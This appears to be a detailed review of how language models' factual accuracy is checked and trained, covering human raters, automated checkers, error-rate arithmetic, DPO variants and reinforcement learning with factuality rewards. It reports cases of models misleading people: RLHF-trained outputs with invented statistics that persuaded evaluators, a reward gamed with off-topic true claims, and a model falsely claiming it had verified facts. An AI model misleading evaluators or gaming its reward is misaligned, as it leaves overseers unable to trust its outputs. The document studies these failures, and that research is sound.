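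In the main task, a small model chose between two answers to a question about a passage averaging about 5,000 tokens, and wrote an argument for its choice. Thirty-five freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. They could see the passage, and they earned twice as much for a correct decision. In a second task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run their own tests on it.

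| Training reward | Wrong outputs accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Imitates judgments on this reading task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Imitates general user preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Program passes two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training barely increased how often the model's outputs were correct. Its arguments became more consistent, and some contained invented statistics or quotations that the evaluators found persuasive. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the model misled people far less often.

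Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, later found serious problems in the code. The training program had cut the passages so short that about 86% to 88% of examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model was never given the passage, so it could reward only how plausible an argument sounded. When they used a newer model and gave the full text to both it and the reward model, training on the general reward raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but reintroduced the missing-text problem, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose.

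They did not repeat the human part of the study or rerun the other two settings. They accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead. Their results leave little reason to think that ordinary training produces as large an effect as Wen and colleagues measured.

The problems with the training don't affect what the evaluators did. With the passage in front of them, they accepted at least 41% of the wrong answers before the model had this training and about two thirds afterwards. The rates are probably lower in claim-by-claim checking, where the annotator sees a short statement without an argument for it. But annotators who read the whole answer first may also be swayed by its argument.

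Experts also miss errors. *NewsBench* (2026), a test of AI news reporting, found relatively low agreement among domain experts on whether claims were factual, so a senior group had to settle the labels. Fact-checkers then reviewed more than 200 claims that the experts had accepted but an AI judge had flagged. In 60% of cases, the AI judge was right or had found a real ambiguity. For example, the experts had accepted a claim that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired, when some remained. The experts were wrong on fewer than 60% of the flagged claims, since that figure includes the ambiguous ones. The other 40% of the flags were false alarms.

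A more direct way to measure annotators' accuracy is to include claims that the researchers already know to be supported or unsupported. *DeepFact* hid such claims among the ones that experts were checking in AI-written research reports, where they made up a quarter of the items. The researchers created most of them by altering real sentences, for instance by attributing a finding to the wrong source or dropping a qualification. *DeepFact* presents the study as evidence that experts working without assistance are unreliable. However, the hidden claims included four unsupported ones for every supported one, so an annotator who rejected them all would score 80%. Accuracy on such a test is therefore hard to interpret without separate figures for missed errors and false alarms.

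### Slower checking by people

With more time, people can check the questions as well as the answers. In *FACTORY*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) assembled 10,156 prompts that ask for long factual answers. Llama models wrote candidate questions from Wikipedia titles, and an automated checker removed the ones the models already answered well. Then 39 annotators spent about five minutes on each remaining prompt, checking that it asked for facts, that public sources could answer it, and that the answer wouldn't change over time. They edited or rejected about 20% of the prompts.

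Automatically written prompts can contain mistakes that affect every answer. For example, one prompt in the LongFact benchmark asks about the role of the United States in the Treaty of Tordesillas, which was signed in 1494, before the United States existed. In FactBench, another benchmark, 16% of the hard prompts use words such as "best" that call for an opinion, which evidence cannot settle.

Twenty-five annotators judged 100 random sentences from each of six models' answers on each benchmark. They could correct the extracted claims before searching for evidence, and each sentence took about 12 minutes. Most models had a factual precision above 90% on LongFact, compared with about 75% on *FACTORY* and 60% on its hardest 421 prompts. The abstract calls the other 40% "not factual", but this includes claims for which the annotators simply found no evidence. The score is also low partly because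 Chen and colleagues chose the hardest prompts by looking for ones on which Claude and GPT models had a precision of around 50%.

At 12 minutes per sentence, a 500-word answer of 25 sentences would take an annotator five hours. Commercial raters get much less time. One person who rated answers from Google's Gemini models told the *Guardian* that her limit for reading, fact-checking and rating about 500 words had fallen from 30 minutes to 15, and she came to doubt the quality of her work. The blog post *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* (2025) quotes her account.

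Professional fact-checkers can also look for faults that don't appear in a list of claims. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (2026), the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks and compared the responses by hand with its own benchmark answers. Besides factual accuracy, it scored whether answers were up to date, consistent from day to day, open about uncertainty and sources, and balanced on civic questions.

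Many of the chatbots' answers to Full Fact's 22 questions were reliable, and none repeated the central misinformation around the more sensitive topics. But some chatbots gave outdated figures as current or presented a rule from one part of the UK as if it applied everywhere. A claim-by-claim checker could easily miss this second kind of error. For example, a page about England would support the claim that voters need photo identification in local elections, although voters in Scottish council elections don't need any. Twenty-two questions are too few to estimate how often chatbots make errors in general, but asking them daily revealed changes that a single test would have missed, such as one model abandoning a coherent answer.

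### When false claims are rare

A checker with apparently good accuracy can give a misleading total if few claims are false. Suppose that 2% of a model's claims are false, and that the checker catches 80% of the false claims and wrongly flags 5% of the true ones. For 1,000 claims, the expected results are:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| True claims | 49 | 931 | 980 |
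| Total | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

The checker flags 6.5% of claims as errors, more than three times the true error rate, and only 16 of its 65 flags are correct. Its verdicts are right for 94.7% of claims, whereas accepting every claim would be right for 98%.

The same checker's flags would be much more reliable on a weaker model. If 40% of the model's claims were false, the checker would flag 350 out of 1,000, and 91% of those flags would be correct. Much of the early evidence about checkers, including FActScore's, came from models with error rates roughly that high. As models improve, false alarms make up more of the measured error rate and hide some of the progress. If a model's true error rate halves from 4% to 2%, the rate measured by this checker falls only from 8.0% to 6.5%.

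The calculation also applies to OpenAI's grader, which flagged 4.5% of the claims by gpt-5-thinking. The grader must have wrongly flagged less than 5% of the true claims in those answers, but if it wrongly flagged 3%, about two thirds of the claims it flagged were true.

If the checker's accuracy is known, simple algebra recovers the true rate. With m for the share of claims flagged, r for the share of false claims caught and f for the share of true claims wrongly flagged,

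true error rate = (m − f) / (r − f).

Here that gives (0.065 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.02, or 2%. But the result is very sensitive to f. It rises to 3.3% if f is 4% and falls to 0.7% if f is 6%. An f measured on another model's answers isn't precise enough, because Min and colleagues' checkers overestimated precision for some models' biographies and underestimated it for others.

### Correcting the total with a small sample

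It is safer to have experts label a sample of the same claims that the checker judged. Suppose it judged 100,000 claims and flagged 6,500. Experts examine 200 of the flagged claims, chosen at random, and 400 of the others. They find 49 false claims in the first group and two in the second. The estimated error rate is

0.065 × 49/200 + 0.935 × 2/400 ≈ 2.1%.

The first term removes the false alarms, and the second adds the errors the checker missed. The 95% margin of error is about ±0.75 percentage points. Without the checker's flags, experts would need to label a random sample of nearly 1,400 claims to get the same margin. At 12 minutes per claim, 600 labels take 120 hours, whereas labelling all 100,000 claims would take 20,000 hours.

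Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the unflagged claims. If the experts had found five errors among the 400 instead of two, the estimate would be 2.8%. Studies that review only a checker's flags or its disagreements with people therefore omit the most important part of the sample, especially if the checker supplies a training reward.

The correction depends on the quality of the experts' labels. If they wrongly reject 1% of true claims, an error rate of 2% will be measured as about 3%. They should work without seeing the checker's verdict or the model's argument, and have enough time to open the pages behind the search results. At least two should judge each claim, with a third settling disagreements. Some claims will stay debatable, and reporting those separately is more informative than forcing them into "true" or "false". A developer also needs a new sample for each new model,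 and for each subject where evidence is harder to find.

Having experts check a sample of claims can't correct for bad questions or missing caveats, because the list of claims they receive includes neither. To find those problems, someone who knows the subject has to read the question and the whole answer, as Full Fact's team did.

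## Training on human error labels and on ranked pairs of answers

Once somebody has found the false claims in a model's answers, training can make such claims less likely. But the most common kind of human feedback doesn't identify individual claims. A rater only chooses the better of two answers, and a reward model learns to predict these choices. If two answers about Alfred Wegener make ten claims each, the rater gives a single judgment for all twenty. If the rater chooses an answer because it is better written, and it dates Wegener's book to 1920 instead of 1915, the choice also counts in favour of the wrong date.

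*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) reports that overall preference scores reflect many kinds of error but under-represent false statements and inconsistency. Annotators also preferred assertive answers, and assertiveness distorted their judgment of errors, so they may prefer an answer that states a wrong date confidently to one that gives the correct date hesitantly.

Early work tried to make facts easier for raters to check. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 to search the web and quote passages as references, so that raters could compare a claim with its source instead of researching it. Raters could add detailed annotations, but only their overall preferences between answers were used for training. Raters still had trouble spotting subtle fabrications, and Nakano and colleagues warn that the method encourages a model to pick convincing sources over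 representative ones.

*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) introduced GopherCite, a DeepMind model whose quotes had to match the source word for word. Raters judged separately whether each answer was plausible and whether the quote supported it, and the reward model was trained on these labels as well as on the raters' overall preferences between answers. On a set of factual questions, 80% of the answers were both plausible and supported, rising to 90% when the model declined to answer the third of questions on which its confidence was lowest. But a quote can support a false statement, as it did in some of GopherCite's answers to TruthfulQA.

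### Marking errors sentence by sentence

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, asked people to mark the errors in a model's answers. The questions were ambiguous and needed a paragraph to answer, such as who was prime minister of Canada in 1920, when two people held the office. The model received Wikipedia passages with each question, so a statement counted as a factual error if the passages contradicted it or didn't confirm it, even if it was true. They used 3,853 questions for training, 500 for development and 948 for testing.

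Wu and colleagues first fine-tuned T5-large, a small open model, on 1,000 human-written answers. The fine-tuned model then answered the remaining training and development questions, and 15 workers, who had passed a test, marked the errors in its answers. The workers rarely agreed on exactly where an error began and ended, so the team used larger units of text, a different one for each type of error, and trained a separate reward model for each type.

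| Error type | Unit | Agreement between two workers | Accuracy of the reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent | Part of a sentence | 83% | 69.6% |
| False or unverifiable | Sentence | 92% | 77.8% |
| Missing information | Whole answer | 85% | 70.9% |

The last accuracy figure is for choosing the more complete of two answers. For comparison, the same workers also ranked answers by overall quality, and a fourth reward model trained to predict their choices was right only 57.2% of the time, little better than guessing. The detailed labels and the rankings each took about six minutes per question to collect, while writing an answer from scratch takes about 15.

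During reinforcement learning, the factuality model scores each sentence +1 if it detects no error and −1 if it detects one. The training program multiplies this score by 0.5 and assigns the result to the sentence's last token. It also assigns a relevance reward at the end of each part of a sentence and one completeness reward at the end of the answer, both with a weight of 0.3. A small penalty keeps the language model close to its starting point.

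The learning method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), then estimates how much each token contributed. A reward counts in full for the token it lands on and shrinks by 5% for each token further back. It has no effect on later tokens. Suppose an answer has three sentences of 20 tokens each and only the second is false. The factuality rewards are +0.5, −0.5 and +0.5. Ignoring the other rewards and PPO's comparison with the reward it expected, the last tokens of the three sentences receive

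- first sentence: 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.95²⁰ + 0.5 × 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ +0.39;
- second sentence: −0.5 + 0.5 × 0.95²⁰ ≈ −0.32;
- third sentence: +0.50.

Training therefore makes the false sentence less likely and the other two more likely. If the answer received only a single score at the end, the same calculation would make all 60 tokens more likely or all of them less likely.

The table shows the share of sentences in the test answers in which the factuality reward model found no error.

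| Training | Sentences with no error found |
|---|---|
| 1,000 human-written answers | 74.9% |
| All the human-written answers | 75.6% |
| 1,000 answers, then overall preferences | 78.1% |
| 1,000 answers, then the three detailed rewards | 81.6% |

The share of sentences with errors fell from about 25% to 22% with training on overall preferences and to 18% with training on detailed rewards. This comparison is biased towards the detailed rewards, because the same reward model was used for training and for scoring the answers. Wu and colleagues therefore had workers mark errors in answers to 200 test questions, and the model trained on detailed rewards again made the fewest factual errors. Its answers were also more complete than those of the preference-trained model in 19.5% of cases and less complete in 9.5%. The workers rated its overall quality higher in 30.5% of cases and lower in 24.5%,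 a difference that could be due to chance if they compared answers to the same 200 questions.

The other two rewards didn't improve accuracy by themselves. When Wu and colleagues removed the factuality reward, the share of sentences with no error found on the development set was 64.0%, compared with 73.5% for the starting model. Raising the weight on relevance from 0.2 to 0.4 shortened the answers by about a third and lowered this share on the test questions from 86.0% to 76.0%. Longer answers had fewer errors here because the model copied more from the passages. This result probably doesn't apply to a model that answers from memory, since it has no passages to copy.

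### Replacing labels with automated rankings

Human labels describe the mistakes of a particular model. Wu and colleagues didn't use their reward models to score ChatGPT's answers, because models trained on T5-large's mistakes might score those answers inaccurately. A developer who relies on such labels may have to collect new ones for each new model. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, avoided human labeling by sampling several answers to each question, ranking them automatically, and training on the resulting pairs with DPO.

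The training questions asked for short biographies of 296 well-known people and for information about 150 medical conditions. GPT-3.5 split each answer into claims, which Tian and colleagues scored in one of two ways. The first was FActScore, which checks claims against Wikipedia. The second measured the confidence of Llama 1, an early open model from Meta. GPT-3.5 turned each claim into a question, Llama 1 answered it 20 times, and the claim's score was the share of answers that fell in the largest matching group.

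Like semantic entropy, this score doesn't depend on whether the claim belongs to the largest group, so a false claim can score highly. It can still rank answers usefully, because models tend to make more mistakes on subjects where their answers vary.

### From claim counts to a preference pair

Suppose a model writes four answers about Wegener, and a checker counts their claims:

| Answer | Claims | Supported | Precision |
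|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 7 | 0.88 |
| B | 8 | 6 | 0.75 |
| C | 4 | 3 | 0.75 |
| D | 7 | 4 | 0.57 |

Tian and colleagues use every pair with unequal scores. Four answers make six pairs, and dropping the tie between B and C leaves five. With ten answers per person, as in their biographies, there are up to 45 pairs per person and 13,320 in all. One of the five pairs about Wegener consists of A, the better answer:

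> Alfred Wegener was a German meteorologist, born in Berlin in 1880. He proposed continental drift in 1912. His book on the theory first appeared in 1920. He died in Greenland in 1930.

and D, the worse one:

> Alfred Wegener was a German scientist who took a doctorate in astronomy in 1905. Most geologists accepted his theory within his lifetime. He died in Iceland in 1931.

The training example consists of the question, these two texts and a label marking A as better. It doesn't include the claim counts, so DPO treats the pair of A and B, which differ by one supported claim, just like the pair of A and D. One wrong verdict could make A and B tie, and two could reverse their order.

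The table shows the average number of correct and incorrect claims per answer, as measured by FActScore, for 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2. The test covered 59 other people and 50 other medical conditions.

| Model | Biographies: correct / incorrect | Error rate | Medical: correct / incorrect | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat, Meta's assistant | 19.0 / 6.4 | 25.2% | 9.6 / 5.5 | 36.4% |
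| Fine-tuned on unranked answers | 12.2 / 5.2 | 29.9% | 11.8 / 6.8 | 36.5% |
| DPO, ranked by confidence | 11.3 / 2.1 | 15.4% | 11.4 / 4.8 | 29.6% |
| DPO, ranked by FActScore | 17.1 / 2.0 | 10.5% | 12.5 / 3.5 | 21.7% |

Training on answers ranked by FActScore produced error rates 58% lower than Llama 2 Chat's for biographies and 40% lower for medical questions. Tian and colleagues highlight these reductions, but the comparison is between a general assistant and a model trained for the kinds of questions in the test. When they applied the same training to Llama 2 Chat, its error rate fell by about 33% for biographies and 13% for medical questions. Those figures are a better guide to what a developer with a finished assistant could have expected.

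FActScore was both the training signal and the test, so Tian and colleagues also had people count the errors in answers by Llama 1. By their count, the share of correct claims in biographies rose from 58% to 85%, close to the gain FActScore measured (67% to 92%). In medical answers it rose from 66% to 84%, while FActScore went from 53% to 81%. The improvement was real in both cases, but FActScore overstated it by about half for medical questions. The people had only the relevant Wikipedia article as evidence, so their counts don't account for anything missing from it.

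The training changed the style of the answers, too. They became less conversational, and some biographies no longer told events in a natural order.

### Why better answers can make worse training data

*FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a model learns accuracy from accurate answers written by somebody else, using biographies by the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. The model wrote some of the training biographies from memory and others with retrieval, meaning that it could read passages about the person while writing. The biographies written with retrieval were more accurate. After training, every model had to write from memory.

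| Model | FActScore | Correct / incorrect claims |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, from memory | 39.1 | 14.4 / 22.0 |
| Untrained, with retrieval | 55.4 | 18.6 / 15.9 |
| Fine-tuned on biographies from memory | 37.9 | 13.4 / 21.8 |
| Fine-tuned on biographies with retrieval | 35.7 | 13.5 / 23.7 |
| DPO: more accurate biography from memory preferred to less accurate one | 41.6 | 15.4 / 20.7 |
| DPO: biography with retrieval preferred to one from memory | 23.5 | 12.7 / 34.9 |

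Models trained on the most accurate answers were the least accurate. Lin and colleagues think this is because those answers contain facts the model hasn't learned. Suppose a training biography names the ship that took Wegener to Greenland, and the model has never learned the name. Training may teach it to name a ship whenever it describes an expedition, and it will often have to make one up. Human-written answers can also contain facts the model hasn't learned, so ordinary fine-tuning can add errors even if every training answer is true.

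The next stage of ordinary training can add more errors, because it rewards answers judged helpful, and judges tend to favour long, detailed ones. In the main experiment, with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, this stage made biographies 22% longer. The average number of incorrect claims rose from 26.8 to 35.0, while the number of correct ones rose only from 21.1 to 24.6.

In FLAME, Lin and colleagues' alternative, the model first classifies each instruction by whether it needs facts, as a request for a brief history of coffee does and a request for a story about a pig who goes to the moon doesn't. Fine-tuning uses human-written answers as usual for instructions that don't need facts. For factual ones, it uses answers that the model wrote from memory after seeing five human-written examples for similar instructions. The model thus learns the form of a good answer without having to imitate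 unfamiliar facts.

The DPO stage uses pairs of answers ranked by helpfulness for all instructions. For factual instructions, it also uses pairs ranked by precision, each made up of the most and least accurate of several sampled answers. It excludes any of these precision pairs whose answers differ by more than half a point in helpfulness on a five-point scale, so that the answers in the remaining pairs differ mainly in accuracy.

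| Llama 2 70B | FActScore on biographies | Correct / incorrect claims | Preferred to ordinary training on general tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training, with examples in the prompt | 53.1 | 15.3 / 13.5 | – |
| Ordinary training | 42.3 | 24.6 / 35.0 | 50% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, then DPO on accuracy only | 47.1 | 19.8 / 23.9 | 40.8% |
| FLAME | 47.9 | 25.9 / 28.5 | 51.2% |

Training on accuracy alone made the model less helpful, whereas FLAME reduced errors without making it less helpful. However, FLAME recovered only about half of the accuracy lost in ordinary training, and more than half of the claims in the resulting model's biographies were still unsupported.

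Lin and colleagues also tried skipping sentences with nothing to check, such as "Of course," when computing the accuracy score. This made the training less effective, and the FActScore for biographies fell from 45.0 to 42.9, probably because the classifier that chose the sentences made too many mistakes.

### Leaving false sentences out of the preferred answer

In the pair about Wegener, ordinary DPO favours the false sentence about the book because it belongs to the better answer. It also discourages the true sentence about his doctorate because it belongs to the worse one. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mask-DPO*, exclude both from the calculation:

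| Sentence | Correct? | Ordinary DPO | Mask-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: German meteorologist, born in Berlin in 1880 | Yes | Encourages | Encourages |
| A: proposed continental drift in 1912 | Yes | Encourages | Encourages |
| A: book first appeared in 1920 | No | Encourages | Ignores |
| A: died in Greenland in 1930 | Yes | Encourages | Encourages |
| D: German scientist, doctorate in 1905 | Yes | Discourages | Ignores |
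| D: most geologists accepted the theory | No | Discourages | Discourages |
| D: died in Iceland in 1931 | No | Discourages | Discourages |

The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its sentences, each given the ones before it. The logarithm of DPO's ratio r for the whole answer is therefore a sum with one term per sentence. Mask-DPO drops some of the terms:

- M(better) = the sum of log r over the correct sentences of the better answer;
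- M(worse) = the sum of log r over the incorrect sentences of the worse answer;
- loss = −log σ(β M(better) − β M(worse)).

The ignored sentences stay in the text as context for later ones, but the loss doesn't reward or penalise them directly. The method still treats each sentence as a unit. If the first sentence of D had given the wrong year for the doctorate, training would have discouraged that whole sentence, including the true statement that Wegener was German.

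Gu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on 8,046 questions about 2,682 topics. A checker called ANAH-v2 judged each sentence, and the answers with the highest and lowest shares of correct sentences formed a pair. The table gives results on 177 questions about other topics.

| Training | Correct sentences by ANAH-v2 | Number correct / incorrect | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.2% | 461 / 476 | 19.4 |
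| Ordinary DPO | 68.4% | 447 / 206 | 23.4 |
| Mask-DPO | 77.5% | 548 / 161 | 25.6 |

By ANAH-v2's labels, masking raised the share of correct sentences by nine points and their number by almost a quarter. The increase in number would be expected if ordinary DPO had been discouraging true sentences. But ANAH-v2 had also labelled the training data, and masking added only about two points on FActScore, which was not used in training. On biographies, a type of question absent from the training data, Mask-DPO raised the model's FActScore from 30.3 before this training to 39.4. Incorrect claims per biography fell from 31.6 to 15.2, but correct ones also fell, from 16.8 to 12.2.

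Masking relies on verdicts about single sentences, which are less reliable than an average over an answer, but an imperfect checker can still help. Suppose that 20% of the sentences in the better answers and 50% of those in the worse answers are false, and that the checker misjudges one sentence in five at random. Ordinary DPO would encourage text that is 20% false and discourage text that is 50% true. With masking, about 6% of the encouraged sentences would be false and 20% of the discouraged ones would be true. The benefit would be smaller for obscure subjects if the checker regularly rejected true sentences about them.

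The choice of checker also affects the ranking of whole answers. When Gu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with Tian and colleagues' method, the model's FActScore on the 177 questions was 22.7. Ordinary DPO on pairs ranked by ANAH-v2 gave a slightly higher score, 23.4, even though Tian and colleagues' method ranks its pairs by FActScore itself.

Training on more topics helped more than training on more questions per topic. A model trained using Mask-DPO with one question on each of 2,682 topics scored 69.0%, as measured by ANAH-v2, compared with 65.0% for three questions on each of 894 topics. The test topics weren't in the training data, so the model must have learned something more general than corrections to particular facts.

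Gu and colleagues think the training realigned the model's internal knowledge. As evidence, they sampled many answers per question from each model and kept the best. The best of 256 answers from the original model averaged 81.0%, while the best of 16 from the trained model averaged 89.8%. But the score doesn't measure coverage, so a model that had learned to leave out doubtful sentences could produce the same result.

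Training also worked better on answers the model wrote itself. Llama scored 77.5% after training on its own pairs, but only 59.4% after training on pairs written by another model, InternLM2. When Llama could read a reference document while writing the preferred answers but not the rejected ones, its score after training fell to 39.4%, lower than before training. Lin and colleagues had found the same with an older model.

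Tian and colleagues and FLAME used versions of Llama that are now several generations old, and Wu and colleagues used an even older model. Later work has kept the automated checker but moved away from fixed sets of pairs, which become outdated as the model changes. For example, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues use DPO only as a baseline to compare with reinforcement learning.

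## Reinforcement learning with a factuality reward

Reinforcement learning, which scores new answers as the model writes them, works best in mathematics and programming, where a program can verify an answer with little computation and almost no mistakes. The reward for a paragraph about Alfred Wegener has to come from a claim extractor, a search and a verifier. All three make mistakes, and over thousands of answers, training will favor the kinds of answers that score higher because of those mistakes.

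Developers have used this kind of training most heavily for reasoning models, which reason at length in writing before they answer. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen and colleagues, released in August 2025 and presented at ICML 2026) compares two reasoning models with similar models that answer directly. The table gives averages over six sets of questions that call for long answers, with VeriScore as the checker.

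| Model | Type | Factual precision | Supported claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | Direct | 51.4% | 21.9 |
| QwQ 32B | Reasoning | 38.3% | 27.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Direct | 55.0% | 30.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning | 44.7% | 27.0 |

QwQ's answers contained more supported claims than Qwen 2.5's, but the number of unsupported claims grew much faster. DeepSeek-R1 did worse than DeepSeek-V3 on both measures. Chen and colleagues suspect that the reasoning models' training rewarded correct mathematics and code but did little to reward factual accuracy. The comparison can't confirm this, since the models in each pair may also differ in other parts of their training. When GPT-4o judged overall quality, it still preferred QwQ's answers to Qwen 2.5's in 68% of cases and R1's to V3's in 55%. A reward based only on such judgments would therefore probably not have fixed the problem.

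### A reward with three parts

Chen and colleagues set out to train a model to reason about facts. Their reward for an answer is

R = F/(T + 1) + λ·log(1 + F) + μ·B,

where T is the number of claims in the answer and F is the number that VeriScore finds supported. The first term is close to factual precision. The second rewards detail, and the logarithm makes each extra claim worth less than the one before. B is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to a reference answer, and 0 otherwise. The judge is the original model, which writes its own answer to the question and then compares the two. The weights λ and μ control how much detail and relevance count. The checker reads only the final answer, not the reasoning before it, and an answer in the wrong format scores −1.

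Consider two answers to the question of who Wegener was. The first is the earlier one with ten claims, eight of them true, and the judge prefers it to the reference. The second states that Wegener was a meteorologist and continues with 29 true statements about weather forecasting, and the judge prefers the reference. With λ = 0.01 and μ = 0.1, the rewards are:

| | Answer about Wegener | Answer about the weather |
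|---|---|---|
| Supported claims / all claims | 8 / 10 | 30 / 30 |
| F/(T + 1) | 0.727 | 0.968 |
| 0.01 × log(1 + F) | 0.022 | 0.034 |
| 0.1 × B | 0.100 | 0 |
| Reward | 0.849 | 1.002 |

The useless answer gets the higher reward. The relevance bonus offsets only about ten percentage points of precision, so a relevant answer with 30 claims would need at least 27 supported ones to earn more.

Something very similar happened in an early experiment. Asked "Who is Leon Wildes?", the model replied that he was an immigration attorney and that details of his work were not readily available. It then listed many correct facts about immigration law. VeriScore would rate this answer as detailed and accurate, because it doesn't check whether claims address the question.

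Chen and colleagues added the 1 in the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, but it also gives short answers lower scores. If every claim is true, an answer with one claim scores 0.5, one with ten scores 0.91, and one with thirty scores 0.97.

### Training and results

Chen and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model already trained as an assistant. They used Llama 4 to generate about 7,000 questions similar to real user prompts and LongFact questions, such as how anti-reflective coatings on lenses work. They used 3,000 of these for fine-tuning, which taught the model to reason about facts before answering. They used the other 4,000 for reinforcement learning with GRPO, which compared four answers to each question. Training the model and generating its answers took 40 high-end GPUs. Running the checker took another 32, even with their faster version of VeriScore.

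The test sets were LongFact, the biographies from the FActScore study, two collections of information-seeking requests called FAVA and AlpacaFact, and the hardest prompts from FactBench and FACTORY. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

| Training | Factual precision | Supported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
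| None | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
| Fine-tuning | 55.9% | 17.5 | 51.0% |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |
| Fine-tuning, then GRPO | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

GRPO raised precision by 23.1 points and the number of supported claims by 23%. The gain in supported claims may be slightly smaller, because the original model's results on the six test sets average 24.1, not 23.5.

DPO achieved almost the same precision but produced lower-quality answers. The comparison is uneven, because Chen and colleagues chose the DPO pairs by precision alone (with similar lengths), while the GRPO reward also included relevance. Their GRPO run without the relevance term is a fairer comparison, and it had a precision of 69.7%, 30.0 supported claims and a win rate of 43.5%. Training on fresh answers therefore accounts for roughly two points of precision, four supported claims and six points of win rate.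 Most of the remaining difference in win rate comes from rewarding relevance, which a developer could also do when choosing DPO pairs.

The results varied widely between test sets. On LongFact, precision rose from 60.0% to 79.4%, but the number of supported claims barely changed. On FACTORY's hardest prompts, precision rose from 22.2% to 54.8% and supported claims from 7.8 to 20.2 per answer, yet GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answers in only 47.1% of cases. The model couldn't search, and it is unlikely to have learned many of the obscure facts those prompts ask for from its 4,000 training questions. The additional supported claims must have come either from facts it had already learned but previously left out, or from a switch to more general statements that were easier to support.

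### Removing parts of the reward

The ablation, a set of training runs that each leave out part of the reward, suggests that general statements explain some of the gain.

| Terms in the reward | λ | μ | Precision | Supported | Unsupported | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | – | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision, detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
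| Precision, relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, more weight on detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The main results use the model trained on precision and relevance, without the detail term. Rewarding precision and detail did best on VeriScore, with the highest precision and 15 more supported claims than before training. But GPT-4o preferred that model's answers only 36.9% of the time. Chen and colleagues read the answers and found more general statements that were correct but less relevant to the question. Adding relevance to a precision-only reward lowered precision by 1.6 points and raised the win rate by 11 points.

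Supported claims rose from 23.5 to 30.0 in this ablation, so rewarding precision alone did not lead to the shorter, less detailed answers that Chen and colleagues warn about. The 1 in the denominator may have helped, although its effect is small once an answer has thirty or more claims.

One pair of answers shows both the improvement and the difficulty of measuring it. Asked about Bellevue Hospital in New York, the original model invented many details and listed the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine among the hospital's psychiatrists. The trained model left out the founder's name and the number of emergency visits, both of which the original model had got wrong. In its reasoning, it wrote that it had verified the hospital's address before, though it could not look anything up. It also credited Bellevue with significant contributions to the development of insulin coma therapy for schizophrenia.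 Chen and colleagues present this as a fact elicited by training and describe it as the therapy's first use. But Manfred Sakel developed the therapy in Berlin and Vienna, and Bellevue only helped to introduce it in the United States.

A human fact-checker might have caught that, but the study didn't use one. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and cite the cost, which they put at $4 per answer based on Min and colleagues' study. At that price, checking 100 answers from each of two models would have cost $800, which is little for a project that used 72 graphics processors, though more careful checking would cost more. The researchers also acknowledge that training against VeriScore may have fitted the model to its quirks.

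### Rewarding only answers without a contradiction

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, use a simpler reward:

- R = 1 if the verifier finds no contradiction between the answer and the retrieved documents;
- R = 0 otherwise.

The prompts came from real conversations with chatbots. For each prompt, Chen, Asai and colleagues searched Google in advance, using an existing answer as the query, and saved up to ten web pages. During training, a program picks the eight most relevant passages from these pages, and Qwen3-32B compares them with the model's whole answer in one step, without extracting claims. This is two to four times as fast as using VeriScore for the reward.

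If the book date in the first Wegener answer is corrected to 1915, the answer still scores 0 if a saved page contradicts its claim that most geologists accepted his theory. An answer that names an invented ship scores 1 if no page mentions the ship. "I don't know" also scores 1. In a group of eight answers where two score 1, GRPO (which here also divides by the standard deviation) assigns +1.73 to each of those two and −0.58 to each of the others, however many errors they contain.

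The table gives results for Qwen3-8B. The first column is the share of claims in long answers that a separate checker found unsupported. The second is the length-adjusted score on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness in which a language model compares answers with a reference.

| Training | Unsupported claims | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 54.7 |
| DPO, pairs ranked by VeriScore | 53.4% | 53.0 |
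| Reinforcement learning, general quality reward | 65.4% | 55.0 |
| Reinforcement learning, VeriScore reward | 40.6% | 42.2 |
| Reinforcement learning, binary reward | 37.5% | 53.9 |

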